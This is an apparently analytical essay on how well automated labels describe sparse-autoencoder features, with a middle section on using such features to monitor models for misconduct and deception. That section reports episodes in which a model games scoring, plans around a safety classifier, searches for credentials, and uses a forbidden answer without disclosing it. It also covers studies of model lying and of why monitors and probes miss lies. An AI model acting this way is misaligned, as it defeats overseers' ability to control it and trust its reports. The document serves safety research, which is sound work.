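Detection cannot reveal this problem. If two features have the same label and are active on the same test passages, they get the same score, even if they differ on other text. The label "fairy tales" could score well both for a feature that responds to "once upon a time" and for one that responds to any story opening.

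McCann proposes a discrimination score as a remedy. The tester finds the feature's neighbours, which are other features often active on the same text. For each neighbour, the judge compares a passage that activates only the feature under test with one that activates only the neighbour, and decides which fits the label better. The score is the share of correct choices, so a label that fits both features equally well gets about 0.5. In the fairy-tale example, the banking column that contains "once upon a time" activates only the wording feature, so the label "fairy tales" would lead the judge to choose the wrong passage. With eight neighbours and four pairs of passages for each, the test takes about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. McCann does not report results from the procedure.

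McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns", which 101 features share, would fall to less than 0.01. This seems too harsh, because a reader who knows the model and layer has far fewer features to choose from. Some of the 101 may also represent much the same thing at successive stages of processing, in which case they can reasonably share a label.

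### Asking people about more than the strongest examples

In most studies that pay members of the public to rate labels, the raters see only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Their ratings therefore measure recall and don't penalize a label that also fits thousands of inputs that don't activate the neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) instead estimates the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across a whole collection of images.

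Most concepts are rare, so a random sample of images may contain no lizards, in which case it gives no information about the label "lizard". Oikarinen and colleagues use a low-compute image-recognition model to guess which images contain the concept. They show raters more of the images that are likely to have a large effect on the correlation, then weight the answers to correct for the uneven selection. An image that contains a lizard but hardly activates the neuron is also more likely to be selected than a typical image, so the method keeps the counterexamples that matter most for testing a label. It reaches the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirteenth as many images.

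Raters also make mistakes. In an earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), nine people rated each of 300 images for five neurons with unambiguous labels, and about 13 percent of the answers were wrong. This matters a great deal for rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard, raters with that error rate will correctly report about 87 of them, but will also report lizards in about 1,287 images that have none.

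Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the answers with Bayes' rule, which takes the rarity of the concept into account. If *m* people rate an image, *k* of them report the concept, each is wrong with probability *η*, and the concept appears in a share *β* of images, the probability that it is really there is

$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}+(1-\beta)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

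With *η* at 0.13 and *β* at 0.01, if two of three raters report a lizard, the probability that it is present is only 6 percent, though a majority vote would count it as present. If all three report it, the probability is 75 percent. This method cuts the number of ratings per image to about a third. Together, the two changes make the evaluation about 40 times cheaper.

The study covers networks that process images, but the principle applies to text. Even in a correlation over all natural text, if a phrase hardly ever occurs outside its usual situation, a label for the phrase will score about as well as a label for the situation, because the few exceptions have almost no effect on the result.

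### Scoring a feature without a label

A label may score poorly because the feature is hard to interpret or because the labelling program described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by removing the label. They show a judge four passages that activate a feature and one that activates only other features, and ask which is the intruder. A judge guessing at random would be right 20 percent of the time.

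Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a small language model and were right 64 percent of the time on average, or 78 percent with passages from the strongest tenth of the activations. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. Their scores had a correlation of 0.83 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but only 0.48 with detection scores, which depend on a label.

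Some researchers argue that someone can understand a feature without being able to put its meaning into a sentence. They call a feature interpretable if a person can tell the passages that activate it from those that don't. People's responses to semantic prosody make this plausible. Readers react to the unfavourable words that usually appear near "cause" but rate the word itself as neutral, so they might sort passages correctly by a tone they would never mention in a label.

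A judge can succeed at the task without understanding what the feature represents. If the four passages are openings of fairy tales and the intruder is about tax, a judge who notices a shared phrase and a judge who notices the genre will both succeed, and their scores will be the same whichever of them is right about the feature. Success also doesn't show that the feature represents one thing, because even random directions in BERT usually had top sentences with a recognisable pattern.

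Paulo and Belrose made the task harder by taking all five passages from the same feature and choosing an intruder with a different strength of activation. If the feature were either on or off, the judge should do no better than guessing, which would be right 20 percent of the time. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, a language model acting as judge found the intruder 51 percent of the time. Weak activations therefore often occur on noticeably different text, which agrees with what the experts saw in Gemma. One label may not describe both strong and weak activations.

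A label also lets one person tell another what to expect from a feature without showing them the passages, which the intruder task doesn't make possible. Someone who can sort passages only by comparing them with examples would have to share the examples, and the next reader might interpret them differently.

### Exposing each mistake

The "unpleasant events" label is a situation-reading mistake, because it describes a situation when the feature responds to a verb. The opposite mistake is to label a feature "forms of the verb 'cause'" when it responds to unpleasant events, however people describe them. If 5 percent of that feature's activating passages contain the verb and almost no random inactive ones do, the label's balanced accuracy is about (0.05 + 1.0) / 2, or 0.53, where chance is 0.5. Ordinary detection therefore exposes this mistake without hard negatives.

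That holds only if the tester draws the activating passages from the feature's whole range. If the tester uses only the strongest ones and they all contain "cause", the label scores 1.0. The table shows the probable result of each test for the two labels.

| Test | "Unpleasant events" for a feature that responds to the verb | "Forms of the verb 'cause'" for a feature that responds to unpleasant events |
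|---|---|---|
| Detection with random inactive passages | Mostly misses the mistake | Exposes it if some activating passages lack the verb |
| Detection with hard negatives | Exposes it with unpleasant events that lack the verb | Exposes it with the verb and a neutral outcome |
| Fuzzing | May expose it, since the label gives no reason to prefer a mark on "causes" to one on "cancer" | May expose it if the feature is active on "cancer" |
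| New passages written from the label | Usually exposes it, since most will lack the verb | Often misses it, since most will describe something bad |
| Discrimination | Exposes it if a neighbouring feature responds to unpleasant events | Exposes it if a neighbouring feature responds to the verb |
| Intruder detection | Has no label to check | Has no label to check |

Fuzzing should in theory be good at separating a word from its surroundings, because the judge has to consider particular tokens. But EleutherAI's judge often failed to recognise passages where the wrong tokens were marked, even though those tokens were chosen at random. A poor fuzzing score may therefore reflect the judge's difficulty with the task rather than a mistake in the label.

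Newly written passages have the most uneven record. They revealed the problem with "belt", and *SAEExplainer* used them as evidence against the web development label. But a language model that writes sentences with "cause" will tend to choose the outcomes people usually write about, so the feature for unpleasant events will be active on most of the sentences and the wrong label will pass. A tester can reduce this problem by asking for sentences where the outcome is good or neutral, such as a joke that causes laughter.

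## Feature labels as evidence of manipulation, guilt or deception

Developers now use features to investigate models that break rules, so a wrong label on a feature for deception can lead them to misjudge a model's conduct, while a wrong label on a feature for Java exceptions just wastes a researcher's time. For example, a feature labelled "guilt" might only respond to the kind of text in which people usually admit to things. If it is active while a model does something it shouldn't, developers may take the label as evidence that the model represented the act as wrong.

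### Looking for misconduct in training

To monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training, Anthropic used an SAE for a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It started with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs, texts that differ in whether a concept is present, and used them to find matching features. Anthropic then added features that had stood out to researchers examining individual transcripts.

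Anthropic then regularly sampled transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation in it was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set, and a program based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. After dropping the clusters that involved only reading or fiction, Anthropic filtered the rest for notable or concerning behaviour, and researchers read the worst cases. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but it never trained the model directly on the activations. Doing so could have taught the model to keep a feature inactive without behaving any better.

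The threshold is relative, so a flag doesn't mean that anything went wrong. For any one feature, about 1 percent of transcripts like those in the calibration set will exceed it, even if all of them are innocent. If a monitor tracks *m* features that vary independently, the share of innocent transcripts with at least one flag is

$$1-0.99^{m}$$

With 50 features that activate independently, about 39 percent of harmless transcripts would be flagged. Real features overlap, so the true share would be lower, but a long list of features will still flag many harmless transcripts. Long transcripts are also more likely to be flagged, because one highly active token is enough.

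If the deceptive texts in the contrastive pairs mostly mention secrets and the honest ones don't, the pipeline may select a feature for secrets rather than one for deception. Dropping the clusters of fiction and reading removes many false alarms, but it leaves those in which the model describes its own harmless action in words that usually go with wrongdoing.

In one flagged episode, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model looked for files about how its task would be scored. Manipulation normally involves a victim, so "gaming a test" would describe this episode better, although the feature may cover both manipulating people and gaming tests. Someone who saw only the label would probably think the model was deceiving a person.

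### Guilt about emptied files

In another episode, Anthropic asked the model for a code change that involved deleting files. Because of a bug in the training scenario, the model had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. As it considered this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic regarded the result as a valid solution, but was concerned that training on such episodes could reward the model for overstepping a limit when it "internally represents" doing so as immoral, and that the habit could spread to other situations.

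This reading assumes that the feature represents what its label names. The feature could instead respond to the kind of text that usually surrounds confessions, in which a writer meets an obstacle, admits that the proper way isn't available and explains what they did instead. The model's plan would fit that description even if nothing in the model's activity marked the plan as wrong. The table lists four tests that should give different results under the two readings.

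| Test | If the feature represents the act as wrong | If it responds to text that usually surrounds confessions |
|---|---|---|
| The user says beforehand that empty files are fine, and the model writes the same plan | Activation falls | Activation stays high |
| The model writes the plan in the flat style of a change log | Activation stays high | Activation falls |
| Someone writes, "I have to admit that I've never liked coriander" | Inactive | Active |
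| The wording stays the same, but the files change from spare copies to a user's only family photographs | Activation rises | Activation barely changes |

The last test is probably the most informative, because if the feature responded only to wording, we would have no reason to expect its activation to rise with the harm. It resembles the test in which Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose of a painkiller.

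The timing of the activation slightly favours the view that the feature represents wrongdoing. People usually confess after an act, and this feature was active while the act was still only an option. But people also write "I know I shouldn't, but" beforehand. The feature could also represent something else, such as the likelihood that somebody will object, which is a fact about other people and not a moral judgment.

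The bigger problem is that Anthropic noticed the episode because the feature was active, so the episode can't show how often the feature is active during innocent substitutions, or inactive during real misconduct. Anthropic ran a comparison of this kind for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It used an activation verbaliser, which describes in words the model's activity at a token. In simulated audits, 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed signs of evaluation awareness, either in these descriptions or in the model's own text. In 465 transcripts of coding work inside Anthropic, seven of about 2,700 turns did.

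The verbaliser therefore seldom mentions a test when there isn't one, at least in ordinary coding. The audits used much more dramatic situations, such as a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, which may resemble tests even when they are real. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes deployments. An equivalent check on the guilt feature would need many sessions in which a model finds a permitted substitute for a missing tool.

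### Evasion, excuses and a second opinion

Anthropic was more cautious about an episode in which a safety classifier blocked something the model was trying to write. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then planned another way to do the same thing. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active although the text mentioned none of these, so the features probably weren't responding to words such as "hidden" or "forbidden". Their activity still doesn't show that the model thought it was doing wrong. Anthropic concluded that they tracked the circumvention of a check, but not a belief that circumventing it was wrong.

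Anthropic also had evidence for this conclusion from the verbaliser, which described the model as treating its task as legitimate and its plan as the right call. Anthropic reports no such description in the case of the emptied files, where its stronger moral reading depends on one feature. If Anthropic had seen only the secrecy features in the later episode, it might have concluded that the model knew it was misbehaving there too.

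Anthropic warns, however, that the verbaliser can invent details. It treats a description as solid evidence of a concept's presence only when the concept keeps recurring, especially at several tokens. Even then, a concept can be present without the model believing it. When a model composes a justification, its activity may resemble that of justified action, because justifications are full of words like "legitimate" and "required". The verbaliser could then repeat the tone of the justification, just as a labeller can repeat the tone of a feature's exemplars.

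Anthropic also did not attribute guilt to the model in the episode where a "jackpot" feature was active. It found no clear evidence in the features or the verbaliser's output that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, only signs that it thought they might be unsafe or cross a boundary.

A third case allows a comparison within a single transcript. Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, but a search the model wrote for another purpose accidentally returned the answer to its task. The model used the answer and didn't disclose that it had seen it. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that this was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active. This change is better evidence than a single high activation because it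 coincided with the model getting the answer. But the text of the transcript changed at the same moment, so a tester would still want to check the features on a transcript in which the model is allowed to have the answer.

Anthropic's interpretation of what followed is less well supported. When the model reasoned that its actions had been unintentional, features for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" were active. Anthropic thought this suggested that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But an honest "I didn't mean to" has the same wording as a dishonest one, and both tend to appear when someone has been accused, so a feature for excuses could also be active on true ones. By Anthropic's account, the search had been accidental, so at least that part of the explanation was true. One could test the theft feature on a transcript in which the model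 sees an answer by accident, says so at once and doesn't use it. If the feature is just as active there, its activity in the original case is not evidence of bad faith.

### When strengthening an unsafe feature reduces unsafe acts

Anthropic also steered the model to test what such features do. In the "jackpot" episode, the model had searched for credentials that it did not have. When Anthropic took this transcript and strengthened a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the search was strongly suppressed. The model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and declined to continue. Going by the label, one would expect riskier behaviour, just as strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature produced more talk of the bridge.

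Weakening the feature also suppressed the search for credentials, but here the model never considered the risky action and continued the task by ordinary means. Someone who measured only how often the model searched would have recorded similar results for both interventions and missed that the other one had largely produced refusals.

In some other settings, moderately strengthening these features made the misaligned action more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Anthropic saw the suppression at strengths well below those that garble the model's output, so general damage probably doesn't explain it. It infers that these features represent the content of a transgressive action but also carry a negative connotation. On this account, the content makes the action more salient at low strengths, so the model is more likely to take it. At high strengths, the connotation engages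 what Anthropic calls a guilt/refusal circuit, which can override the action.

A simpler explanation doesn't involve a separate connotation. Post-training teaches a model to refuse unsafe requests. If steering makes the model represent a request as more unsafe, it should refuse more often, though perhaps only once the signal is strong enough. This explanation, too, predicts that weak steering could encourage the action and strong steering could prevent it, so the shape of the curve can't show which explanation is right.

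Anthropic's other evidence comes from emotion directions, which it derived from stories, as Sofroniew and colleagues had. It compared them with the feature's direction by cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{e}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert}$$

Here **d** is the feature's direction and **e** is the emotion's. Their similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and high in arousal, meaning agitated rather than subdued. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but their similarity to the feature was only 0.13, which is an angle of about 82.5 degrees. Any one of these three accounts for 0.13², or 1.7 percent, of the feature's squared length.

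A small similarity can still be larger than chance would produce. Two random directions in a space of *n* dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions, so 0.13 would be about eight times that. But because the directions in a trained model are not random, a fairer comparison would be with other code features. If a feature for tidy, well-tested code were just as similar to "hateful", the 0.13 would not be evidence of risk.

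Ten out of ten is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The directions for "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" probably resemble one another, so a feature close to one will tend to be close to the others, and the ten results are far from independent. None of the top three is guilt, and they are mostly reactions to somebody else's actions, which fits disapproval better than remorse. Because the emotion directions come from stories, some of the similarity could reflect subject matter, such as harm, that stories about hatred share with writing about dangerous code.

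Other steering experiments in the system card link negative emotion with caution. When Anthropic strengthened directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed", the model deliberated less and took more destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. Strengthening directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected and suggested that negative emotion may lead the model to stop and think, as rumination does in people. A negative component in the "unsafe" feature could plausibly work the same way.

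Anthropic could test this by removing the component and steering with the rest. If **ê** is an emotion direction scaled to length 1, the remainder is

$$\mathbf{d}'=\mathbf{d}-(\mathbf{d}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{e}})\,\hat{\mathbf{e}}$$

Since several emotions are involved, the researchers would need to remove all the directions those emotions span. If **d**′ still produced refusals at the same strength, the feature's similarity to those emotions would not be the reason for the refusals.

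The idea of a feature with both content and a negative tone is only analogous to semantic prosody. Unlike "cause", which has a neutral definition, "unsafe" is negative by definition, so a negative tone in an "unsafe" feature might belong to its content, or to what linguists call connotation. A closer parallel would be a feature for something neutral, such as file permissions, that had a negative effect because its exemplars came mostly from reports of attacks.

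Linguists counted how often words for bad things occur near "cause" and then measured readers' reactions, whereas Anthropic changed a feature's strength and observed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence about the feature's effect, but without a count of the contexts in which the feature is active, it doesn't show that the negative tone came from those contexts.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed related to social bias or political views. It warned that automated labels capture the topics of the text that activates a feature, but not necessarily the direction it pushes the model. Strengthening a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised a measure of gender bias by 10 percent and one of age bias by 13 percent. Strengthening a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers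 by 21.6 percent, while a feature about immigration itself changed them by only 3.9 percent. The model may link opposition to abortion with opposition to immigration because the same people often express both.

### Lies that don't activate deception features

A monitor also fails if its deception features are inactive when the model lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden teams. They gave each model a made-up transcript that stopped in the sixth round, with the other players demanding to know the model's allegiance. The model was secretly the leader of the fascist team. The rules forbade lying, but the next president could pardon anyone who did. All 38 models lied at least once, over two to 30 games each.

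DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined features of Gemma 2 whose automated labels referred to dishonesty. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. The researchers concluded that automated labels fail to capture strategic dishonesty.

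The labels may nevertheless be fair descriptions of the text that activates these features. People write "betrayal" and "misinformation" when they discuss dishonesty. A liar avoids such words, and "I am a Liberal" looks the same whether it is true or false. A feature for discussions of deception would then be inactive during most lies, so the label "deception" would be adequate for searching news articles but dangerous for a monitor. The feature that did respond, "secrecy in interactions", may be just as active when a real Liberal tells the truth, because the whole game depends on secret roles. Anyone who wanted to use it as a lie detector would first have to compare its activity when players lie and when they tell the truth.

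DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. In a version of the game with snails and slugs, the model led the slugs but kept saying "I am a Snail", even with the features set to their minimum. Setting the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to its maximum didn't stop the lie either. Steering a feature for bananas, however, could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

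The banana result shows that the steering tool could control a topic. Lying is harder to remove, because a model can avoid bananas by talking about something else, but a slug that answers honestly will probably lose the game. The model could also draw on several features at once, so weakening any one of them might do little. The failure to stop the lying is therefore good evidence against relying on these labels to turn lying off, but weaker evidence that none of the features contributes to it.

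The second experiment seems more encouraging. It gave Llama 149 prompts about insider trading and compared features, without relying on their labels, between cases where the model made the trade and cases where it refused. The two groups separated clearly. However, the most distinctive features had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". One would expect such labels if the features distinguished placing an order from declining to place one. Making an illegal trade is also not the same as lying about it, so the experiment shows little about deception.

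### Deception features that do change behaviour

A later study, *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026), had much more success with steering. It examined Qwen3-4B using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what part of a layer computes from its input. Weakening ten frequently active deception features turned every deceptive answer into a non-deceptive one. Lim and colleagues used "deception" in a quite different sense from *The Secret Agenda*, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

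The researchers gave the model a secret word and an instruction such as "it needs to stay hidden", then had a user ask for the word. They counted the answer as deceptive if the model kept the secret, although a model that did so was following an instruction and could do it without saying anything false. To find the features, they started from words in the prompts such as "hidden", "private" and "confidential", traced their influence through the model, and kept features that changed the outcome when steered. Success at steering was therefore partly built into the selection. Weakening these features may make the model lose track of the instruction.

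Lim and colleagues also steered very strongly, adding or subtracting five times a feature's activation. A "weakened" feature therefore went from its normal value to minus four times that value. Strengthening the ten features made 21 percent of the non-deceptive answers deceptive, but it also made half of the deceptive ones non-deceptive, which we wouldn't expect from the label "deception". The two most influential features were labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". Weakening this pair ended all the deceptive answers, but weakening other pairs from the top ten ended 45.8 percent of them on average. The pair does seem to have an unusually large effect, and its labels describe the experiment better than "deception" does.

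*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses directions derived from the model's activity during instructed or spontaneous deception, rather than feature labels. Each direction comes from either the end of the prompt or the response. The table shows a judge's average deception score for fabrication when the researchers subtracted each direction on prompts that invite spontaneous deception. Without steering, the average was 6.2.

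| Direction subtracted | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, from the prompt | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Instructed, from the response | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| Spontaneous, from the prompt | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Spontaneous, from the response | 2.3 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| Range for six random directions | 4.5–7.0 | 4.1–10.5 | 3.1–11.8 |

At the lowest strength, all four directions reduced fabrication by more than any random direction did. So some directions in the model's activity can reduce spontaneous deception, even if the features that DeLeeuw and colleagues found by their labels did not. At the highest strength, three of the four scores fell within the range for random directions. The fourth direction, taken from spontaneously deceptive responses, more than tripled the average fabrication score at strength 1, where the judge still rated the text 99 out of 100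 for coherence. Subtracting the same direction at first lowered the omission score from 49.7 to 37.4, then raised it to 75.4, although by then coherence had dropped to 56. A developer who assumed that subtracting more "deception" always makes a model more honest could make it less honest.

How well lies can be detected has also depended on the kind of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on one set of lies and tested them on others. The table shows the AUROC for a simple probe of Mistral Small 3.1 at two depths, where 0.5 is chance. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the same dataset, using the model's activity on a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive.

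| Kind of lie | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same kind, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.13 means the probe ranked the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie about 87 percent of the time, which is much worse than chance. One possible reason is that a false denial of hazardous knowledge resembles an ordinary refusal, and the probe may have learned to associate refusals with honesty. The high scores in the last column show that the model's activity differs between lies and honest answers within each dataset, but each probe could be using something peculiar to its own dataset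 rather than dishonesty. SAE features did not solve the problem. In tests on Gemma 2 27B, Moustafa and colleagues found that probes on these features performed about as well as probes on the full activity.

### How far to rely on the monitors

Anthropic has increasingly turned from labelled features to descriptions of the model's activity. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the method "revealed" that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task. "Revealed" is probably too strong, given the system card's warning about invented details. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, checked their audit findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. Changing the prompt is especially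 useful because it can separate the model's situation from the words that usually accompany it.

Independent methods don't always agree. For evaluation awareness, Anthropic also built a probe from contrastive prompts and found that it was noisy and only weakly correlated with judgments based on the verbaliser. Anthropic had more confidence in the transcripts that both methods flagged. That is a sensible way to choose which cases to publish, but it doesn't show which method was right when they disagreed.

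*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic considers it more urgent to improve, test and use monitors that read a model's internal activity. Lindsey is concerned that reading only outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

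## Whether usual company is part of what a feature means

A developer who sees a "guilt" feature activate takes the label to name what the feature stands for, not just what usually surrounds it. But a language model mostly knows guilt from text, as one word among others. One could object that for such a system there is no difference between content and usual company, so a labeller has nothing to confuse. The objection has three steps:

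1. A language model learns only from which words occur together.
2. The company that words keep therefore fixed what each of its features stands for.
3. That company is therefore the features' content.

### The case for the objection

The linguist Zellig Harris defined an element's distribution as the total of all the environments in which it occurs. According to the distributional hypothesis, which goes back to Harris and Firth and predates language models, words with similar distributions have similar meanings. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how this works in language models. Training adjusts each token's list of numbers to improve the model's predictions of the next token, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists, even though the model is never given a definition of "dog" or shown a dog.

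The meaning of some words may consist entirely of their relations to other words. "And" doesn't refer to an object, and someone who knows how it combines with other expressions knows what it means. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) extends this idea to all of language. On its account, the structure and frequency of an expression's relations to other expressions determine its meaning, even if it refers to nothing outside language.

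Hauser and Schwarz reach a similar conclusion from experiments on people. Readers judged an outcome more harshly when something "causes" it than when something "produces" it. Hauser and Schwarz argue that a word's company is therefore part of its meaning, and that the two verbs are not true synonyms. They also cite research in which participants were less likely to find someone guilty of "rape" or "sexual assault" than of "nonconsensual sexual intercourse". If a word's company can affect a verdict, leaving it out of an account of meaning seems odd.

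### Where the argument fails

The first step is an exaggeration. Some models also learn from images, and post-training adds feedback on a model's answers. Even plain text carries information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote it. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one study in which researchers could predict the coordinates of cities from language models' internal activity better than chance. In another, researchers gave GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colours, and it then did well at giving the codes for others. It had learned about the colours themselves from the words that usually appear near their names. Coelho Mollo and Millière caution that this doesn't prove that the model's states refer to colours, since one can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things.

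The second step confuses how a system learned something with what it learned. A child who has only seen dogs on leads can still learn the word "dog", and will use it for a dog without a lead. Similarly, training on the same fairy tales could produce a feature for a phrase, a genre or the start of a story.

The third step uses "company" in two senses. Harris's distribution includes every environment, however rare, whereas usual company includes only the typical ones. Suppose that 98 of every 100 passages containing "once upon a time" open a fairy tale. One feature responds to the phrase wherever it occurs, and another responds to it only when it opens a fairy tale. They differ on two passages in 100, and a labeller who reads 20 of these passages at random has a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no exceptions. The features have the same usual company but different distributions, so even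 someone who equates meaning with distribution should say that they differ in meaning.

The distributional hypothesis also doesn't imply that a word means the same thing as the words it often appears with. Under the hypothesis, "cow" and "goat" are similar in meaning because they appear in similar contexts. "Cow" and "milk" often appear together, but "cow" doesn't mean "milk".

A word's usual company can also change a sentence's tone without changing what the sentence asserts. "Smoking causes cancer" and "smoking produces cancer" sound different, but no discovery about smoking would make one true and the other false. A labeller would still have to separate the assertion from the tone, even if we called both "meaning".

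A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that features stand for anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a thought experiment by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts answering them, though it has no idea what a coconut is. Its internal states seem to reflect which words occur together without standing for anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that on most current theories, a state has content because of its causal and historical relations to what it stands for, and that a language model can have such relations indirectly, through the people who wrote its training text. These theories also require that a state with content can misrepresent something.

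### Bacteria that follow a compass

In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske, looking for a simple case of a state being wrong, discussed a kind of ocean bacterium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) describes the case. These bacteria need oxygen-free water and contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the Northern Hemisphere, following the field north also takes them down, towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Near the bar magnet, the bacterium's magnetic state is wrong if it stands for oxygen-free water but right if it stands for local magnetic north, in which case the bacterium dies from following accurate information.

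A feature can present the same puzzle. It might be active on "once upon a time" wherever the phrase appears, but not on fairy tales that open with other words. When it is active, later layers make "princess" and "miller" more likely. The phrase corresponds to magnetic north, and the fairy tale to the oxygen-free water. When the phrase appears in the column about banking, the feature is active and "princess" becomes more likely, though no tale follows. Either the feature has misrepresented the column as a fairy tale, or it has correctly represented the phrase.

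Correlation alone can't settle which. Dretske had earlier defined a strict kind of correlation called indication. A state *R* indicates a condition *C* if *C* holds and

$$P(C\mid R)=1$$

given certain background conditions, such as the absence of bar magnets. In its normal surroundings, the bacterium's state indicates both north and oxygen-free water. Indication also can't be wrong, because *C* has to hold for *R* to indicate it.

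A looser causal theory, on which a mental state stands for whatever causes it, runs into what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a small fox makes Joan think that she sees a cat, the fox is one of the causes, so her thought must mean "a cat or a small fox". Every apparent error becomes part of the content, so no thought is ever mistaken. A feature's label can have the same problem if the labeller adds each surprising activation to it. The label might end up as "openings of fairy tales, or remarks about old bank managers". No passage seen so far contradicts this label, but it is little help in predicting whether the next passage will activate the feature.

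*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies Fodor's problem to artificial neural networks and concludes that correlation alone can't determine what a network's internal states represent. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the brain. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one could represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture. If carrying information is enough for representation, the cell represents all three.

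Fodor's solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987, was asymmetric dependence. On this account, foxes can cause thoughts of cats only because cats do, but cats would cause them even if foxes didn't. To test for a similar dependence in a feature that responds to both a phrase and a situation, researchers could suppress the earlier features that recognise the phrase and see whether the response to the situation disappears, then do the reverse. If only the first intervention removed both responses, the phrase would be the better candidate for the feature's content.

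### What a theory of content implies for a label

Other theories start from what a state responds to, what it is for, or what its user does with it. Karen Neander's theory starts from what the state responds to. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are food. Its visual system can't detect nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected the system for responding to it. Neander therefore concludes that the frog's visual state stands for something small, dark and moving. By the same reasoning, the bacterium's state stands for the direction of the magnetic field, and the story feature should be labeled "the phrase 'once upon a time'".

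On this kind of theory, a feature doesn't always stand for the wording. A death can lead someone to write "I'm sorry for your loss", so bereavement can indirectly activate the feature, whereas a lack of oxygen doesn't cause the magnetic field. Neander holds that a response represents a distant cause rather than a nearer one if the system came to respond to the nearer one as a means of responding to the distant one. A feature that responds to condolences in many different words might therefore stand for bereavement, even though only words reach the model. The case for saying that the story feature stands for tales is weaker, because the feature doesn't respond to tales that open differently.

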